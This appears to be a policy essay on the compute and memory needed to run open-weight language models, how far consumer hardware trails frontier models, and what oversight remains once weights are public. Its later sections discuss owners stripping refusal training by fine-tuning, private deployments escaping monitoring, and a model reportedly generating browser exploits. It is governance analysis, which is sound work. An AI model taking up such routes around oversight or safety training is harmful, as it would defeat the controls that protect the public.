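Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory and can read about 1,800 gigabytes per second. At 4 bits each, 27 billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes. The card has to read all of them for each token, so its ceiling for one user is

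1,800 / 14 ≈ 130 tokens per second,

or about a hundred words. Reading the weights takes nearly 8 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes less than one, so a card with faster arithmetic and the same memory would hardly be faster.

The card also has to store and read the KV cache, which holds intermediate results from the text processed so far. Epoch AI allows about 7 gigabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens, plus 2 gigabytes for software. This brings the total to around 23 gigabytes, which fits on the card. But the card must then read 21 gigabytes for each token, which lowers the maximum speed to about 85 tokens per second. Some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens before they finish an answer. Epoch AI estimates that this would need a cache of about 16 gigabytes, which would fill the card's remaining memory, although engineers have ways to shrink the cache.

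Software lowers the speed further. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* attributes this to severe bottlenecks in the programs that run the model. Even at a third of the maximum speed, the card would generate text much faster than anyone can read.

### Models with a trillion parameters

At 4 bits per weight, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. Sixteen gaming cards could barely hold them, with almost no room for a cache. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory.

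Most of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models. Amazon's Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion for each token. This makes the model much faster but doesn't reduce the storage it needs, because the next token may need any of the experts. The table compares Ergo with a model of the same size that uses every weight for each token. The last column assumes a memory speed of 614 gigabytes per second, which matches Apple's best laptop, though that laptop has only 128 gigabytes of memory.

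| Model at 4 bits | Storage | Read for each token | Ceiling on eight H100s | Ceiling at laptop memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, all used | 14 GB | 14 GB | 1,900 tokens/s | 44 tokens/s |
| 1.1 trillion, all used | 550 GB | 550 GB | 49 tokens/s | 1 token/s |
| 1.1 trillion, 55 billion used | 550 GB | 28 GB | 970 tokens/s | 22 tokens/s |

These ceilings count only the time spent reading weights, and real machines fall well short of them. Generating a token with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B requires reading under 3 gigabytes of weights, so the previous version of the Apple laptop could in theory produce about 200 tokens per second. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports 40 to 60.

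Owners can fit larger models on small machines by storing their weights in fewer bits. The same article describes an 81-gigabyte version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model. It stores most of the experts at about 2 bits per weight and the more sensitive parts at 8. Owners can also keep part of a model in slower memory outside the graphics card. Epoch AI notes that extreme compression tends to harm quality and that using slower memory makes the model run more slowly. Analog chips would ease the bandwidth limit but, at their present density, would make the storage problem worse.

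The largest models are too big for any home machine. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its published weights take up 1.56 terabytes. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the serving software vLLM needs at least eight GB300 chips to run the model, and a configuration from Mozilla lists 64 or more accelerators. Eight GB300s equal about 20 H100s, which is over the limit of 16 in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. An eight-H100 server running Ergo, with little memory to spare, would be under the limit.

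### How far consumer machines trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on one top gaming graphics card, priced under $2,500, matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It fitted one trend line to the scores of leading small open models and another to those of frontier models, then measured the average distance between the lines.

| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
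|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of several tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between competing answers | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from the South Korean company LG that is small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, scored 74 per cent in July 2025.

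Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The lag is longest on LM Arena, where users ask their own questions, which fits that warning. But small models were catching up there too, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which collects the group's research on the subject, lists no newer estimate for consumer hardware. Two sources from 2026 give a partial update. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open model that would run on Apple's top laptop. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and takes up only 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it also fits on a gaming card. These scores are for uncompressed models, and a 4-bit copy would probably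 score one to three points lower, according to the article. The article also describes the rise as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but the index's points aren't units of intelligence. The laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes throughout. Nearly all the improvement came from better models, and controls on new chips would not have prevented it.

The other source, Mozilla's report on open models, has data to 1 September 2026 and uses an earlier version of the same index. The best open model of any size scored 3 points below the best closed model. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below it, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below. That GPU may be a data-centre chip with far more memory than a gaming card, so the gap for consumers could be wider. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so its report of a large gap on small machines is more credible.

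### How far the best open models trail

The lag is shorter when there is no limit on hardware. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The lag grew to six months when the open model's score had to be strictly higher. An earlier study found an average lag of three months from 2023 to October 2025.

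In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag again on 3 December, using an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until a better open model comes out, so these figures depend on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November.

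The true gap between open and closed models is probably larger than three or four months. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. It also notes that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. The gap also varies by field. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model.

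By these estimates, a new ability appears first in a closed model, reaches people with a server or a small cluster about three to seven months later, and reaches owners of gaming cards some months after that, if the 2025 estimate still holds. Abilities spread faster this way than through the access effect in training, because the people running the model don't pay for the training run.

### Why sharing makes data centres cheaper

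A data centre gains efficiency by serving many users each time it reads the model's weights, but it can serve fewer users at once when each has more text. Suppose one H100 runs the 27-billion-parameter model. The weights leave about 66 of its 80 gigabytes for KV caches, and each user needs about 0.9 gigabytes per thousand tokens of text, using Epoch AI's allowance. The table shows the approximate maximum number of users for different amounts of text.

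| Users at once | Text per user | Data read per round | Tokens/s for each user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 tokens | 15 GB | 225 | 225 |
| 70 | 1,000 tokens | 77 GB | 44 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 8,000 tokens | 21 GB | 160 | 160 |
| 9 | 8,000 tokens | 78 GB | 43 | 390 |

Sharing the chip among users raises its output about 14-fold when texts are short, but slows replies. When texts are longer, it raises output only 2.4-fold, because users can share the model's weights but each needs a separate cache. Many newer models have smaller caches, so they gain more from sharing.

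Mixture-of-experts models need even more simultaneous users to run efficiently. Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. An operator therefore needs 896/16 = 56 simultaneous requests for each expert to have one request on average, and about 2,800 for 50 requests to share each read of an expert's weights from memory. A private owner running a single request still gets the model's speed, but not the lower cost per request that comes from serving many at once.

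Private machines also stand idle. The hardware cost per token of a gaming card that runs one hour a day is 24 times that of the same card running around the clock. A company with customers in many time zones can keep its chips much busier.

Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that a version two to three times faster costs twice as much, as one would expect if faster replies leave fewer users to split the cost.

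### One agent and 100,000

An agent may work for hours, reading files and checking its own results, whereas a chatbot stops after answering. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the average output of reasoning models was growing fivefold a year. At 20,000 tokens per user, the H100 in the example has room for only four caches. Running a team of agents multiplies the memory needed, because each has its own cache. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an informal estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold.

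One agent still needs very little hardware. A gaming card that draws 575 watts can run a 27-billion-parameter model, and an eight-H100 server that draws 10.2 kilowatts can run one the size of Ergo. The table gives estimates of what 100,000 agents working at once would need. The first three rows use the 27-billion-parameter model and the ceilings above. The last two use the Nvidia results for agents per megawatt mentioned earlier, which come from a different test.

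| Arrangement | Hardware for 100,000 agents | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A gaming card for each agent | 100,000 cards, about $250 million | 58 MW |
| Shared H100s, 8,000 tokens each | 11,000 chips, about $330 million | 14 MW |
| Shared H100s, 1,000 tokens each | 1,400 chips, about $43 million | 1.8 MW |
| Nvidia's result for H200s | Not calculated | 38 MW |
| Nvidia's result for GB300s | About a dozen racks of 72 chips | 1.6 MW |

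The estimates are rough. The ceilings count only the delay from memory reads, the power figures exclude cooling, and a manufacturer's test is likely to overstate the performance of its newest product. Real agents also pause while other programs run, which would let more of them share a chip.

Even so, a workforce of 100,000 agents probably doesn't need a building that a satellite analyst would notice. All four shared arrangements fall below 50 megawatts, the lower limit of the Federation of American Scientists' study, and the most efficient takes up a few rows in an ordinary data centre. The chips are much easier to trace than the building. A dozen GB300 racks are equivalent to about 2,200 H100s, nearly 140 times the draft treaty's registration limit, and only a few suppliers can deliver the racks.

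### What oversight remains once weights are public

*Beyond Training*, which Samar Ansari of the University of Chester published in September 2026, rates 20 ways to govern models in use. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the monitoring is accurate, and seven restrict the system. Commercial products already exist for 15 of the 20. Companies that sell access to models count tokens for billing, link requests to customer accounts, limit each customer's request rate, filter outputs and can cut off a deployment.

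A mechanism can be in use without being secure. Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms against four possible adversaries (the model's developer, the company that runs it, the user, and someone who modifies it), each at three levels of capability. Of the 154 combinations that apply, Ansari rates the mechanism adequate in 38, about a quarter, and rates none adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings involve judgement. A second rater who checked seven of the mechanisms agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

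The ratings also assume that a commercial provider runs the model. Ansari treats private use of open weights as a gap in coverage. On a private machine there is no bill, no account and no provider to set limits or switch anything off. The developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the weights retain that training when they are copied, but the owner can remove it by fine-tuning. Ansari finds that only controls outside the model still work after such changes.

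Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs can both show which model produced an output. Ansari expects enclaves to be practical for inference in two or three years, while cryptographic proofs need perhaps five to ten years of research. Both depend on the operator's cooperation, so neither reveals an operator who doesn't use them. Measuring the power used by each request is another option, but it is speculative even in data centres.

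However, people also use open-weight models through hosting companies. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of hosted models, Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026. All of that traffic goes through companies that could identify customers and refuse them. People who rent chips to run their own copy also leave records with the cloud company, though these show the rental and not what the customer asks the model to do.

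### Whether this case is already beyond monitoring

Monitoring has already failed for single copies of fairly capable models, if it was ever possible. People have the necessary graphics cards at home, a machine running a model draws no more power than one running a demanding game, and nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Some of what these models can do is dangerous even at a small scale. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had used published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to create working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

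Others stress how much hardware the best models need. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that running a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos is very expensive, and that if the weights were public, far more people could download them than could obtain the machines to run them. It argues that such a release would strengthen the best attackers without giving every teenager a weapon. Mozilla's figures support the point about hardware, since Kimi K3 is free to download but most people who have a copy can't run it.

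That argument is correct about any new model, but not for long. In May 2026 the laptop ran far better models than any that would have fit on it two years earlier. A requirement for server hardware therefore delays widespread use of an ability by months but doesn't prevent it, and the delay helps only where defenders can use the extra time.

Other harms depend on running many agents at once. Replacing a large workforce or holding millions of simultaneous conversations takes thousands of chips, however good the models become, and anyone attempting it also competes with companies that get more output from each chip. As chips and models improve, a fixed number of agents will become harder to notice, but those companies will also be able to run more agents.

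The last opportunity to control who can run a single copy of a model comes before the developer publishes the weights, and training-compute thresholds don't reliably cover capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That is below the European threshold of 10^25. Yet the model scored 148 on the Capabilities Index, close to the 150 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, which was trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission could still designate such a model because of its capabilities, but it would have to act before the release to affect who can run it.
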